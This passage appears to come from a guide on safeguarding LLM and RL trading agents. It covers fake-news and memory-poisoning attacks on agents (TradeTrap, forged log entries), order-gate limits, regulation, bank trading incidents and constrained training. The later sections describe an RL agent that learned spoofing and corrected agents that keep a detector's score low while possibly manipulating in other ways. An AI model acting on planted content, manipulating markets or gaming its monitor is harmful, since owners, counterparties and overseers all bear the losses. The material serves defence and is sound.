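Another way to cross-check is to use models from different companies. Li, Gonsalves and colleagues (2026), in *TRUSTTRADE*, had several models write separate reports and gave more weight to claims the reports agreed on. Part of a claim's score is its support, the share of reports that contain it. If five models read the same feed and all repeat a fake story from it, that story has 100% support, while a genuine but obscure company filing that only one of them finds has 20%. The method may well remove errors that a single model invents,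 but it offers little protection when all the models have read the same false story. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it can suppress correct minority evidence, and their experiments measured returns and stability, not resistance to planted fakes.

### Why the text alone is not enough

A text filter checks only the words of a report, so it can't distinguish a careful fake from a genuine first report when both have the same wording, length and named source.

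Suppose an agent receives 1,000 dramatic reports, 20 of them fake, and a filter blocks anything with an official source and an urgent tone. If the filter catches 90% of the fakes, it blocks 18. If the 980 genuine reports look the same, it also blocks about 882 of them. Loosening the filter would let through more genuine news, but also more fakes. Wang and Saxena therefore recommend reporting a defence's success against attacks together with the share of genuine news it blocks.

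Small edits to real articles are harder still to detect. In *AutoRedTrader*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) generated versions of real Bitcoin news with a changed figure, cause or direction, and kept only those that stayed close to the original and passed a misinformation detector. The attack changed 27% of an agent's decisions. This is well below 62%, but the agent, the asset and the kind of fake all differ. Part of the attack also altered the agent's instructions to induce biases such as overconfidence, which someone who can only post content could not do.

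Liu and colleagues found that a summary of past prices made the agent more robust. That fits the GPT-4o result, where the model resisted fakes that contradicted its market data. Ordinary code can guard against fake indicators more reliably than the model by calculating every indicator from the price feed and discarding any that arrive as text. Price data is less help against an invented arrest, because if the price has not moved, the report may be false or the agent may have seen it before the market reacted.

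### Checking the source, and what the delay costs

Fourteen of the 15 systems in the review take news as input. None of the papers describes both recording where each item came from and requiring a second source. Wang and Saxena rated the published designs, not running products, so some systems may have added such checks since. A builder who starts from one of these designs should still expect to add both.

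Source verification stops an anonymous post that claims to come from a news agency, but it would not have stopped the four historical hoaxes, which arrived through a hijacked news account, fake verified accounts and a press-release service. An agent that relied on source labels would probably have accepted all four.

Under a stricter rule, the agent acts only on claims that appear in an official channel, such as a company's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. This works for earnings or a resignation, which companies have to disclose. It helps less with an arrest or an explosion, because the first true report also comes without a filing.

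A second source helps only if it is independent. Two websites that copy the same post do not corroborate each other, and an adversary can easily open a second account. The designer therefore has to choose the outlets in advance and check that the second one reports the event from its own information. Wang and Saxena recommend corroboration across separate feeds but did not test it.

Every such check takes time. Wang and Saxena estimate that the advantage from a piece of news lasts seconds to minutes. In their review, they timed TradingAgents, which uses several roles and a debate, at more than 240 seconds per decision in its fastest configuration. If a check adds another five minutes, the trade may come too late to profit from the news.

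Suppose an agent can place a $10,000 order on a dramatic report. If the report is true, acting at once earns $200 and acting after confirmation earns $50. If it is false, acting at once loses $300 and waiting loses nothing. Waiting is then better on average only if more than one report in three is false:

share of fakes × $300 > share of genuine reports × ($200 − $50)

The share of fakes in past data would almost certainly be far below a third, so an agent relying on that data would act at once. But an adversary who learns that the agent acts at once can publish more fakes, and the owner finds out only after the losses.

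One compromise is to trade a tenth of the order at once and the rest after confirmation. A true report then earns $65, and a false one costs $30. When the share of fakes is known, this does no better on average than the better of the two simpler rules. It is useful when the share is unknown, as is normal with an adversary, because it limits the loss from each fake. Wang and Saxena propose a similar rule, under which no single unconfirmed item can change the portfolio by more than a set fraction. It also limits the damage if one post prompts many agents to sell together.

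How much an agent loses by waiting depends on its job. A portfolio agent that trades once a week loses little by waiting an hour. An execution agent with a fixed number of shares to sell may not need news, in which case its designer can remove that input.

### Altered account records

A false record can do more damage than false news because it affects every later decision. *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) divides a trading agent into four components open to attack: market information, strategy, account records and order execution. The published experiments attack the first three. They replayed prices from one October for about 100 large US stocks and gave each agent $5,000. An *adaptive* agent chose its own tools and steps, while a *procedural* agent followed a fixed sequence of analysis, decision and order.

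| Attack | Agent | Return | Maximum drawdown | Largest single holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | Adaptive | 11.6% → 5.3% | 4.7% → 4.9% | 80% → 77% |
| Reversed signals in the agent's instructions | Adaptive | 7.8% → 0.9% | 2.3% → 8.1% | 39% → 100% |
| | Procedural | 0.9% → 0.6% | 1.6% → 1.8% | 19% → 16% |
| Invented trades in the position file | Adaptive | 7.8% → 1.9% | 2.3% → 3.4% | 39% → 43% |
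| | Procedural | 1.0% → −0.2% | 1.5% → 1.7% | 16% → 15% |
| False answers when the agent looks up its holdings | Adaptive | 7.8% → 9.8% | 2.3% → 3.1% | 39% → 63% |
| | Procedural | 0.9% → −61.0% | 1.6% → 92.0% | 19% → 100% |

The 61% loss occurred because the agent kept selling shares it no longer owned. For example, if an agent sells its ten shares but its software still reports a holding of ten, it will borrow ten more and sell those too. After five such sales, it owes 40 shares. The market rose that month, so the growing debt became more expensive to repay. The adaptive agent's records instead showed a holding of zero, so it kept buying the same stock. This increased its return because the market was rising, but its largest holding grew from 39% to 63% of the account. Here too, a check on profit alone would have missed the problem.

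These results cover a single month in which the market rose, and they leave out fees and slippage (the gap between the expected price and the price obtained). That omission matters most for the reversed instructions, which raised the adaptive agent's trades from 47 to 391. At 25 cents per trade, the agent's 0.9% gain would become a loss of about 1.1%.

Yan and colleagues also report that the procedural agent resisted fake news, returning 5.8%, "close to the clean baseline". But its clean return in the other experiments was about 1%, and the paper includes no matching run with genuine news. The claim that procedural agents handle false news better needs more evidence.

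An agent's record can be wrong even if nobody edits it. In another experiment, a compromised data tool reported that Microsoft and Apple had fallen by about 60%, and a day later that they had recovered. The agent bought, then sold everything. On the third day it decided to do nothing because it still counted nine Apple shares that it no longer owned. A simple filter on extreme price changes might have blocked the false prices, but the model itself made the error about the shares.

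False news can also end up in an agent's own records. According to the review, four of the seven systems with released code save memories to disk and reuse them without checking their contents. TradingAgents keeps its past decisions in a text log, and the model can reproduce the marker that separates entries. A planted article could therefore lead the model to add a forged past decision to the log, which would influence later trades long after the article had disappeared. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) cites experiments in which small changes to the memory of crypto agents built with the ElizaOS framework led to unauthorised transactions.

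### Records the agent cannot write to

The basic defence is to check the agent's cash, holdings and completed trades with the broker before every decision instead of relying on its memory, though the agent can still keep notes on its reasoning. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of agents that handle money, also recommends tagging each memory with its source and time and rejecting entries from untrusted sources. Tags help to trace and remove false memories, but a properly sourced memory can still be false.

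*Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) proposes a stricter design that assumes an attacker can write anything into the agent's memory. The software that runs the agent keeps a separate ledger and adds an entry only after a step has taken place. Writing to the ledger requires a secret key that only this software can use. If the agent is about to skip a position check because its notes show that it did one a minute ago, the software looks for that check in the ledger instead of relying on the notes.

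However, an accurate ledger does not protect the agent if it reads the ledger through compromised software. In the experiment with the 61% loss, the trade record stayed correct, and the attack changed only the answer on its way to the agent. The order gate therefore needs its own connection to the broker, with credentials that the agent cannot use. If the broker's records show a holding of zero and the agent tries to sell ten shares, the gate can reject the order unless the owner has allowed short selling (selling borrowed shares). That rule would have blocked the procedural agent's second sale.

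The record also has to be current. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes rollback attacks, in which the machine's operator restores an earlier saved state, erasing everything recorded since. An old copy of a ledger can pass every test for forgery because it is genuine. Before relying on a record, the gate should compare the number and time of the record's latest trade with the broker's, and block new orders if either differs.

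## Set the limits and their numbers

An order gate with reliable records still needs rules to apply to them. A rule usually begins as a fear, such as losing too much in a day, and a machine can check it only after somebody decides what to measure and how much is too much. For a $1 million account, the finished rule might read:

Every second, the monitor should calculate the loss since yesterday's close by taking the account's value at that close, adding deposits and subtracting withdrawals since then, and subtracting the account's value now. If the loss exceeds $10,000 or any price is more than ten seconds old, the monitor should reject every order that does not reduce a position.

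Without the adjustment for deposits, a deposit of $15,000 would hide a loss of $15,000. If the rule counted only completed sales, the agent could hold a stock that had fallen by $15,000 and show no loss. The last sentence covers missing data, which designers easily forget. For example, an order-value limit that treats a missing price as zero will pass an order of any size.

### A catalogue of limits

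The numbers below are illustrations for the same $1 million account, trading stocks at around $20 a share.

| Limit | Example | Data it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order price | Within 2% of a reference price | A recent price from an independent source | Many small losses inside the 2% |
| Order size | 1,000 shares | The order itself | The difference between a $2 share and a $2,000 share |
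| Order value | $20,000 | The order and a price | Repeated orders |
| Message rate | 50 new orders, changes and cancellations a minute | A count of messages | A few very large orders |
| Repeated executions | The same trade five times in ten minutes | Recent orders | A loop in which each order differs slightly |
| Position | 5,000 shares of one stock | Holdings and open orders | Rapid buying and selling |
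| Leverage | Total positions of 1.5 times the account's net value | All positions, debts and prices | Large price moves in stocks bought without borrowing |
| Concentration | 10% of the account in one stock | Holdings and prices | Different stocks that fall together |
| Daily loss | $10,000 | Account value now and at the last close | A smaller loss every day |
| Drawdown | 5% | The account's highest past value | Sudden falls that go straight past 5% |
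| Permitted instruments | A list of 200 stocks | A list that the agent cannot edit | Bad trades in permitted stocks |
| Transfers out | None | Destination, amount and the day's total | Money lost through trades at bad prices |

A position limit has to count orders that have not traded yet. Suppose the agent holds 4,000 shares and sends three buy orders for 800 shares each. Any one order would bring the position to 4,800, which is within the limit, but all three would bring it to 6,400, which is over the limit.

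Price moves can push leverage and concentration past their limits without any order. If an account with $1 million of its own money holds $1.5 million of stock, its leverage is 1.5. If the stock falls 20%, the account holds $1.2 million of stock and still owes $500,000, so its net value is $700,000 and its leverage is 1.7. A gate that checks leverage only when an order arrives will miss this increase, so a monitor has to check leverage between orders too.

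The two loss limits cover different periods. An agent that loses $9,000 every day never reaches the daily limit of $10,000, but it exceeds a 5% drawdown on the sixth day.

### Why limits on single orders are not enough

An agent capped at $20,000 an order and 50 orders a minute can still trade $1 million a minute. Over a 390-minute trading day, it can trade $390 million, or 390 times the value of the account.

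A fault could make the agent buy and sell the same stock repeatedly, losing 0.05% of the value of each trade to the gap between the best buy and sell prices. Suppose it loses $500 a minute this way while its position never exceeds $20,000. The daily loss limit would stop it after 20 minutes, at a loss of $10,000. If the agent traded $250,000 on its busiest normal day, the owner could add a cumulative limit of $400,000 on the value traded each day, and the same fault would then lose at most $200.

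A cumulative limit must add purchases and sales together, because subtracting one from the other would give a total near zero in this example. It should also count open orders, and remove their value from the total only when the exchange confirms a cancellation. For limits on shorter periods, a rolling window is safer than a count that restarts every clock minute. With a limit of $60,000 a minute, a count that restarts would let the agent trade $60,000 at 10:00:59 and another $60,000 a second later.

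The same problem arises when software splits a large "parent" order into smaller "child" orders. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), guidance from the EU's securities markets authority, calls for value or volume limits on the parent order and on each child order. It also calls for a check that the child orders together do not exceed the parent order, so that an algorithm stuck in a loop cannot keep trading.

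Citigroup had such a loop in May 2021. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the UK bank supervisor, which fined the firm's London trading company, an algorithm working on one client's order sent about 600 child orders a second and had generated 1,066,493 by the time staff stopped it. Four months earlier, the business had asked to remove some checks that another system already performed. A software bug also switched off the checks on duplicate child orders, volume and price. The monitoring staff saw nothing because their alerts came from the duplicate-order check. A separate cap on messages would have stopped the loop whether or not any orders traded.

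### Transfers need their own cap

An agent that buys stock at a fair price can still sell it, but it may get nothing in return for a mistaken transfer, and crypto transfers are irreversible.

In February 2026, an experimental crypto agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to send about $300 of a token to a stranger on social media and sent its entire holding instead. Its builder, Nik Pash (writing as pashpashpash), explains the error in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. Other people had created the token in the agent's honour and given the agent 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens. Then a software error made the agent's session unusable, and in the new session it had no memory of the gift. The agent bought about $300 worth of tokens, checked its balance only afterwards, and mistook the 52 million tokens it saw for its purchase.

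OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, attributes the loss to a misread request. The builder's account is more useful to a designer because it shows that the agent understood the request but got its own balance wrong, an error that better message reading would not have prevented.

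ForkLog valued the lost tokens at about $250,000, the OECD at $441,000 and the builder at roughly $450,000. The recipient sold them within about fifteen minutes for around $40,000, according to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*. The larger figures are the number of tokens multiplied by a market price that a sale of that size would push down.

A cap of $500 per transfer would have blocked the payment at any of these valuations. A dollar cap depends on a price, which can be wrong or missing for an obscure token, so a second cap should limit the share of any holding that can leave in a day. At 1%, the agent could have sent at most 520,000 tokens. The gate would also have to add up transfers over the day, or the agent could empty the account $500 at a time.

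The $50,000 that the builder had put into the agent's wallet did not cap the possible loss, because the gift raised the wallet's value to several times that amount. A separate account limits losses only if money that arrives later is removed. Most trading agents never need to pay anybody, so their transfer limit should be zero.

### How to choose a number

The agent's past orders show what order sizes a cap must allow. Suppose the agent sent 10,000 orders last year. Excluding known errors, 300 exceeded $5,000, five exceeded $20,000 and none exceeded $50,000. Suppose also that blocking a genuine order costs $20 on average, because the price moves during human review. Finally, suppose a mistaken order is as large as the cap allows and loses 10% of its value.

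| Cap | Genuine orders blocked | Cost of blocking them | Loss per mistake | Total with 2 mistakes a year | Total with 50 mistakes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 300 | $6,000 | $500 | $7,000 | $31,000 |
| $20,000 | 5 | $100 | $2,000 | $4,100 | $100,100 |
| $200,000 | 0 | $0 | $20,000 | $40,000 | $1,000,000 |

The $200,000 cap is a poor choice in both cases because it costs far more per mistake than the $20,000 cap and saves only $100 a year in blocked orders. The $5,000 cap is cheaper than the $20,000 cap once there are four or more mistakes a year. Accidents alone might cause two mistakes a year, but an adversary who has learned how to provoke them could cause 50.

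The daily loss and drawdown limits also help against that threat. With a $20,000 order cap, the daily loss limit stops the agent after about five such mistakes in a day. If the adversary spreads them over more days, the drawdown limit stops it after about 25.

A second limit should depend on the stock's liquidity. An order for $20,000 of a $20 stock is 1,000 shares, which is 0.01% of a day's trading if the stock's daily volume is 10 million shares and 10% if it is 10,000. A cap of 1% of daily volume would allow only 100 shares of the thinly traded stock. It would allow 100,000 shares of the heavily traded one, worth $2 million, so the $20,000 cap would limit the order instead. The gate should apply whichever cap is lower. It should use the median daily volume over the past month or so, because two cooperating accounts can inflate one day's volume, which would also raise an average.

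A firm that doesn't compare its limits with the market can set them too high to prevent disruptions, as Merrill Lynch did. *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016), a press release from the US securities regulator, the SEC, says that the firm caused at least 15 market disruptions between late 2012 and mid-2014. For one stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, the firm allowed orders of up to 5 million shares, or about 63 days of trading. Other limits were as high as 25 million shares, and the firm cut those limits to 50,000 after the investigation began. It paid a $12.5 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

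SEC Actions' *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges*, a legal summary of the case, describes two of the orders. In September 2012, a trader sent a customer's order for 200,000 shares of Tyco to the market at once, although the customer had asked to spread it over the whole day. The price rose 4% in less than two seconds. In April 2013, the firm used the wrong algorithm for an order to sell 381,020 shares of Qualys, and the price fell more than 99%, also in less than two seconds.

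Both customers intended to trade those amounts, and the mistake was the speed, so a limit based on the size of past customer orders might have let both through. A designer therefore needs one limit for orders that software will spread over hours and a much lower one, based on the number of shares normally available near the best price, for orders that trade at once. Merrill Lynch periodically reviewed its controls and confirmed that they functioned as expected, but it never considered whether limits that high could be effective.

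Setting limits too low can cause losses as well as delays. The Prudential Regulation Authority describes another Citigroup case, from May 2018, in which a client wanted the firm to buy and sell the same 3,516,027 shares at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff split the purchase in two and resubmitted the first part, for 2 million shares, without a price limit. They did not notice that the sale had been rejected until the closing auction was over. Without the matching sale, the purchase pushed up the closing price, which fell back the next morning, and the firm lost $2.7 million. If an agent sends linked orders, the gate should pass or reject them together.

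A new or retrained agent has no past orders, so its owner can use simulated orders to set low initial limits, then raise them as a live record builds up. If a limit blocks nothing for a year, the agent may be behaving well or the limit may be far too high. The owner can find out which by sending oversized orders through a test copy of the gate.

### What EU and US rules require

The EU rules for firms that trade by algorithm are known as RTS 6, formally *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017). Article 15 requires five controls before an order reaches the market:

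- a price collar, applied to each order and over a period of time
- a maximum order value
- a maximum order volume
- a maximum number of messages
- a limit on repeated automated executions

A firm may omit one of the five controls if it does not fit the strategy or if another control already serves the same purpose, but it must justify the omission in its annual self-assessment. Exchanges run their own checks on price, value and volume (FCA, *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls*), and ESMA states that firms should not rely on those alone. None of the five covers concentration, drawdown or transfers out of the account, so an agent could comply with all of them and still lose most of its owner's money over several weeks.

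ESMA's guidance is not binding, but it is the most detailed account of how supervisors expect these limits to work. Hard limits, which it calls hard blocks, are compulsory, and it strongly recommends soft ones. A limit that a trader or trading desk can override does not count as hard. Traders also must not split a blocked order to get around a hard limit. Risk and compliance staff should take part in any change to the numbers. Between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup's traders made about 985 changes, including 31 increases, to a maximum-value limit in a client quotation system without the required approval.

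Soft limits should have lower thresholds and alert both the trader and the monitoring staff. ESMA recommends requiring the trader to take an active step to override one, such as entering the order details again. This gives a person time to notice an error, but a trading agent can re-enter the same wrong details in milliseconds. For an agent, a soft limit is useful only if the alert goes to a person and the agent has no credentials to dismiss it.

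ESMA also suggests writing hard limits into the trading algorithm where possible. This suits a conventional program, but an agent that can edit its own files or run code might change those limits. The authoritative limits should be in the gate, where the firms in the FMSB review already put theirs.

ESMA expects firms to choose the numbers using a documented method based on quantitative data. The method should consider the type of trading, the instrument, the exchange, the firm's tolerance for risk, and current prices, liquidity and volatility. Firms should test their controls before using them, after a major change to the controls or the market, and after any event that suggests the controls have failed. They should also count how often each limit triggers.

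ESMA considers it good practice to update limits during the day as market conditions change. But if a price collar widens when volatility rises, an adversary can loosen it by making the price jump. A fixed maximum that the automatic update cannot exceed would limit the damage.

RTS 6 doesn't mention AI, but ESMA applies it to AI in three ways. Firms should consider the risks of signals from reinforcement learning, neural networks and generative AI when they design their limits. They should consider testing an algorithm again after retraining it, and should watch for small adjustments that add up to an untested material change. They must also be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. This may be hard for complex models, where FMSB has warned of practical limits to explanation. The EU's AI Act does not currently class algorithmic trading as a high-risk use.

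In the United States, Rule 15c3-5 applies to brokers and dealers with direct access to the market, including those that give customers access. The rule is meant to limit the firm's financial exposure (*Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*, Federal Register, 2010). The firm must reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital threshold. The SEC requires an overall threshold for each customer and for the firm itself, with finer ones by sector or security where appropriate. The firm also needs controls against erroneous orders, and its chief executive must certify compliance every year.

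The rule contains no formula for the thresholds. SEC staff guidance leaves them to "reasonable business judgment", Mondaq reports. The Merrill Lynch case shows that this discretion has limits. In a parallel case, several exchanges found the firm's size and value limits too high to prevent errors without further controls, according to Markets Media.

The US rule protects the broker, so it only partly protects a customer's agent. A customer who trades with $1 million in cash and borrows nothing can lose all of it without exposing the broker to loss. Anyone who connects an agent to a brokerage account should therefore add their own loss limits.

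### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

The best-documented failure of trading limits began with a typing error. A client of Citigroup in London wanted to sell futures on a world stock index, and a trader tried to hedge part of the resulting risk by selling $58 million of European shares. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the FCA, the UK's markets regulator, and the notice from the Prudential Regulation Authority trace the order through each control.

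The trader's usual tool for building the basket was unavailable, so the trader entered the order directly and typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field. Each unit of the index was worth $7,684.40, so the system created orders to sell 349 stocks for a total of $444 billion.

The trader did check the total, but the price feed for that field had failed and the software used a default price of −1. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, which looked like the intended sale of $58 million. Other fields showed the true value, but the trader did not look at them.

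At 08:56, a pop-up listed 711 warnings, 65 from hard limits and the rest from soft ones. Only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. At the bottom of the list was a warning that the basket had exceeded a soft limit of $100 million on its total value, but it gave no amount because of the missing price. The trader overrode all the soft warnings with one click. A last box then showed the remaining total of about $196 billion, nearly 3,400 times the intended amount, and the trader clicked "OK".

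| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket created by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard limits on single orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| Passed to the trading system | 291 | $196 billion |
| Not accepted because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Began to trade | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended by automatic controls while trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |

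By the time the trader cancelled the basket at 09:10:30, the system had partly filled almost all of the 284 orders, selling $1.4 billion of shares. The algorithm was designed to spread its sales over the day, so in 14 minutes it sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it had received. An index of European shares still fell just over 4% within five minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades, and the two regulators fined it £61.6 million in total.

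Both regulators identified the lack of a hard limit on the basket's total value as the main failure. The existing limits applied to each stock separately, at $2 billion or 200 million shares. The intended basket averaged about $166,000 per stock, so the value limit was some 12,000 times the average order. Citigroup's New York desk had had a hard limit on total value since May 2013. By 2022 that limit was $4 billion, and it would have cancelled the entire basket.

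A second rule would also have done so. Citigroup blocked any order sent straight to an exchange if it exceeded 95% of the stock's average daily volume, but orders sent through its algorithms had only a soft limit of 30%. The firm already had both rules it needed, but neither applied to this route. It tested its systems one at a time and never followed an order through all of them, a test that might have exposed the gap. For a trading agent, the equivalent test is to send an oversized order down every route to the market and confirm that it is blocked each time.

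Another control suspended trading in a stock after its price had moved by a set percentage. Staff had raised this threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it for more than two years. On the day, the control suspended eight orders. The FCA concluded that the original 5% threshold would have suspended more orders and reduced the amount sold. A temporary increase in a limit should have an expiry date, after which the old limit returns automatically.

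The monitoring teams did not raise the alarm in time. The team that monitored internal orders was on leave and, six minutes before the error, had handed its duties to a desk that normally monitored clients' orders. That desk received 284 alerts about orders above $25 million and passed none on. Its staff were phoning colleagues and reading newswires to find out why the market had fallen. A separate risk team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, 20 minutes after the cancellation, got no answer and followed up four hours later.

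The trader found the mistake at 09:07, while looking at a risk screen for another reason. The screen should have shown the desk gaining $1.075 billion of exposure to the market, but it showed a negative exposure of $800 million that was growing quickly. Cancelling the basket took several attempts.

Within two weeks, Citigroup added the $4 billion limit on total value and the 95% limit on volume. It cut the limit for each stock from $2 billion to $250 million and returned the price control to 5%. These limits would stop a repeat of the same error but not a smaller one. If a trader typed an extra zero and entered $580 million, the basket would pass the new value limits and trigger only the soft limit of $100 million.

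## Train and test the agent under the limits

An order gate can enforce limits on an agent whose training ignored them, but the agent may then trade poorly. Suppose the agent with 100,000 shares to sell still holds 50,000 with ten intervals left, and the participation cap allows 2,000 shares per interval. The gate cuts every order to 2,000, and the agent ends the day with 30,000 unsold shares. Training can teach an agent to plan around its limits, and testing can estimate how often it would breach them without the gate.

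### Put the limit into the training goal

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) gives the agent a cost as well as a reward. Here the cost can be 1 for every interval in which the agent exceeds its participation cap, and 0 otherwise. The problem is then:

maximise E[R(π)] subject to E[C(π)] ≤ d

Here π is the policy, R(π) the day's total reward, C(π) the day's total cost, and E the average over many days. The designer chooses d, say 0.1 breaches a day.

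Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises a single number, so the usual method combines the two scores with a multiplier λ, which cannot be negative:

L(π, λ) = E[R(π)] − λ × (E[C(π)] − d)

This expression is called the Lagrangian. Training searches for the policy whose L is highest when λ is set to make that policy's L as low as possible. If a policy breaches too often, the bracket is positive and raising λ lowers L without limit, so the policy will not be selected. For a policy that stays within the bound, the lowest possible L is its full reward.

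In practice, training alternates between two steps. With λ fixed, it improves the policy using the reward r − λc, where r and c are the reward and cost of one interval. Then it measures the average cost and updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (average cost − d))

The multiplier λ acts as a penalty on each breach. It rises while breaches are more frequent than the bound allows and falls while they are less frequent. The step size η sets how fast λ changes.

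Suppose the agent has one chance a day to breach the cap. A breach saves $300 on 90 days out of 100 and $2,000 on the other ten, when prices fall fastest. Let λ start at $200 and η be 100.

| Round | λ | Breaches in 100 days | Average cost − d | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200 | 100 | 0.9 | $290 |
| 2 | $290 | 100 | 0.9 | $380 |
| 3 | $380 | 10 | 0 | $380 |

Training stops there, with the constraint satisfied exactly. The agent still breaches its cap ten times in 100 days, always on the worst days, when heavy selling does the most damage to the price. This is the best solution to the problem as the designer wrote it, because a bound on an average doesn't restrict any particular day.

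Setting d to zero requires the agent to avoid every breach, since costs are never negative. But most policies include some randomness during training, so they will occasionally breach the limit, and λ will rise each time and never fall. Eventually the penalty can outweigh the reward, and the agent may learn to trade as little as possible. Even a policy with no breaches in training has met the bound only in the simulated market.

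### Other ways to train for safety

A fixed penalty is a multiplier that never updates. In the example, a penalty of $500 also leaves ten breaches. A penalty of $2,500 removes them all, but the agent would still breach the limit on a day when doing so saved $3,000. The designer has to guess the right penalty in advance, and it depends on the market.

*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) shows this in a toy problem with eight states, where a trader tries to reach a profit target and can spoof to overcome a shortage of willing counterparties. When spoofing cost the same as honest trading, it was among the best actions in most states. Raising its cost from 1 to 4.53 removed it from the best actions in every state. Making spoofing unreliable was less effective. Even when it worked only 10% of the time, it remained among the best actions in some states. The 4.53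 figure is specific to this toy problem and doesn't carry over to other markets.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) deals with the size of losses. The 5% CVaR is the average loss on the worst 5% of days. Compare two policies over 100 days:

| Policy | 95 ordinary days | 5 worst days | Average daily profit | 5% CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Gains $1,000 | Loses $10,000 | $450 | $10,000 |
| B | Gains $300 | Loses $1,000 | $235 | $1,000 |

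Training on average profit alone selects A. If the goal is average profit minus a tenth of the CVaR, A scores −$550 and B scores $135, so training selects B. However, a CVaR of $1,000 could be the average of four days without a loss and one day with a loss of $5,000. The CVaR estimate is also noisy, since only 50 of every 1,000 simulated days contribute to it.

CVaR offers some protection against an adversary. The 5% CVaR equals the highest average loss that an adversary could cause by making some days up to 20 times as likely as they are in the simulation. A disastrous state that occurs on one simulated day in 10,000 therefore counts as if it occurred on one day in 500. An adversary who can reproduce that state every morning far exceeds this 20-fold limit.

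The remaining option is to train with the order gate switched on. The agent then encounters the 30,000 unsold shares in simulation and learns to start selling earlier. But if the gate cuts oversized orders without penalizing the agent, the agent has no reason to send smaller ones. It may learn to request 50,000 shares every time and rely on the gate to reduce the order, which would be dangerous if anyone later loosened the gate or sent orders by another route. A small penalty for each intervention discourages this. The designer should also run the finished policy in simulation with the gate off and count the breaches it attempts.

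A limit can also be built into the formula that calculates the agent's action. In *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, Koulouris and Campajola (2026) calculate each trade of their execution agents as m + h × tanh(z), where m is the middle of the permitted range, h is half its width and z is a number derived from the neural network. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, no network output can produce a trade outside the range.

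The best default for a live agent is to train with the gate on, adding a CVaR term if rare large losses are the main worry. A Lagrangian suits quantities for which the average is what matters, such as messages sent per trade. None of these methods helps with a behaviour that nobody has expressed as a cost.

### The agent that discovered spoofing

Byrd's *Learning Not to Spoof* gives the clearest example of such behaviour. Its simulated market contained 500 traders who placed random orders around a private valuation, 500 who traded when the price strayed from their valuation, and ten fast traders who predicted prices from the order book. Byrd added a reinforcement learning agent whose reward was the profit or loss on each completed position, minus a small charge for every message to the exchange.

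The agent could buy at the current price, place a buy order slightly below it, renew that order, cancel its orders, sell everything or do nothing. These are all ordinary actions, and nothing in the reward referred to spoofing, yet the agent learned to buy shares, place large buy orders it did not need, wait for the order-book traders to push up the price, then sell its shares and cancel the orders. With false orders of 1,500 shares, it made about $121,000 a day, while a version that could not place waiting orders or cancel them made $405.

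The order of these actions matters. Byrd gives two sequences made of the same eight steps:

- **Spoofing:** buy at market; place three buy orders below the best price; sell at market; cancel all three orders.
- **Not spoofing:** place a buy order and cancel it; sell at market; place two buy orders; buy at market; cancel both orders.

A gate that checks each order on its own receives the same eight messages in both cases and passes all of them. The orders break the rule only in combination, because the waiting orders create a price that the sale then exploits. A control for this needs the agent's recent history and a description of the forbidden pattern.

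Byrd trained a neural network to learn that description from data. A hand-written spoofer traded in the simulated market, and the network learned to tell its sequences of 20 actions from other traders' sequences, using only the type and direction of each action. It misclassified 37 of about 522,000 test sequences. The network outputs a score between 0 and 1, which Byrd used to correct the agent in two ways.

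- **Reward shaping** multiplies the reward for a profitable sale by (1 − score). If the detector gives a score of 0.9, a profit of $1,000 counts as $100 in training.
- **Action reranking** works when the agent chooses. It adds each possible action to the recent history, scores the result, and multiplies the action's estimated value by (1 − score), which makes suspicious actions less likely.

The reranking formula can misrank actions if their estimated values are negative. Multiplying −$100 by 0.1 gives −$10, so a suspicious action that is expected to lose money would score higher after the correction.

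| Agent | Average detector score | Mean daily profit | Mean result of order-book traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written honest rule | 0.000 | $517 | −$1,654 |
| Learned, unable to cancel | 0.000 | $405 | −$1,776 |
| Learned, uncorrected (2,500-share orders) | 0.755 | $61,764 | −$756,587 |
| Learned, with reward shaping | 0.072 | $19,987 | −$86,130 |
| Learned, with action reranking | 0.043 | $21,871 | −$83,964 |

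The uncorrected agent's detector score is an average over all order sizes. Both corrections cut the score by at least 90% and kept about a third of the profit shown for that agent, and less than a fifth of its best result. They also removed its rare, very large losses, which Byrd suspects came from false orders that were filled by accident.

The last column of the table casts doubt on Byrd's conclusion that the corrected agents made a good profit without learning to spoof. The order-book traders lost about 50 times as much to the corrected agents as to the honest rule, and the corrected agents earned about 40 times as much as that rule. They may have found a legitimate strategy that the honest rule lacked, or a form of manipulation that the detector does not recognise because it learned from a single hand-written spoofer. The detector's score cannot show which, because the agents trained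 to keep it low. A fair test would use a second detector, built from different spoofers and not used in training. Byrd acknowledges that the method can only inhibit behaviour that the detector recognises.

Under US guidance, reckless trading is not spoofing, so Byrd thinks an agent that learned to spoof without anyone intending it might not break the current rule. An owner who saw this behavior in testing and used the agent anyway would have a harder time making that argument.

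### Agents that learn not to compete

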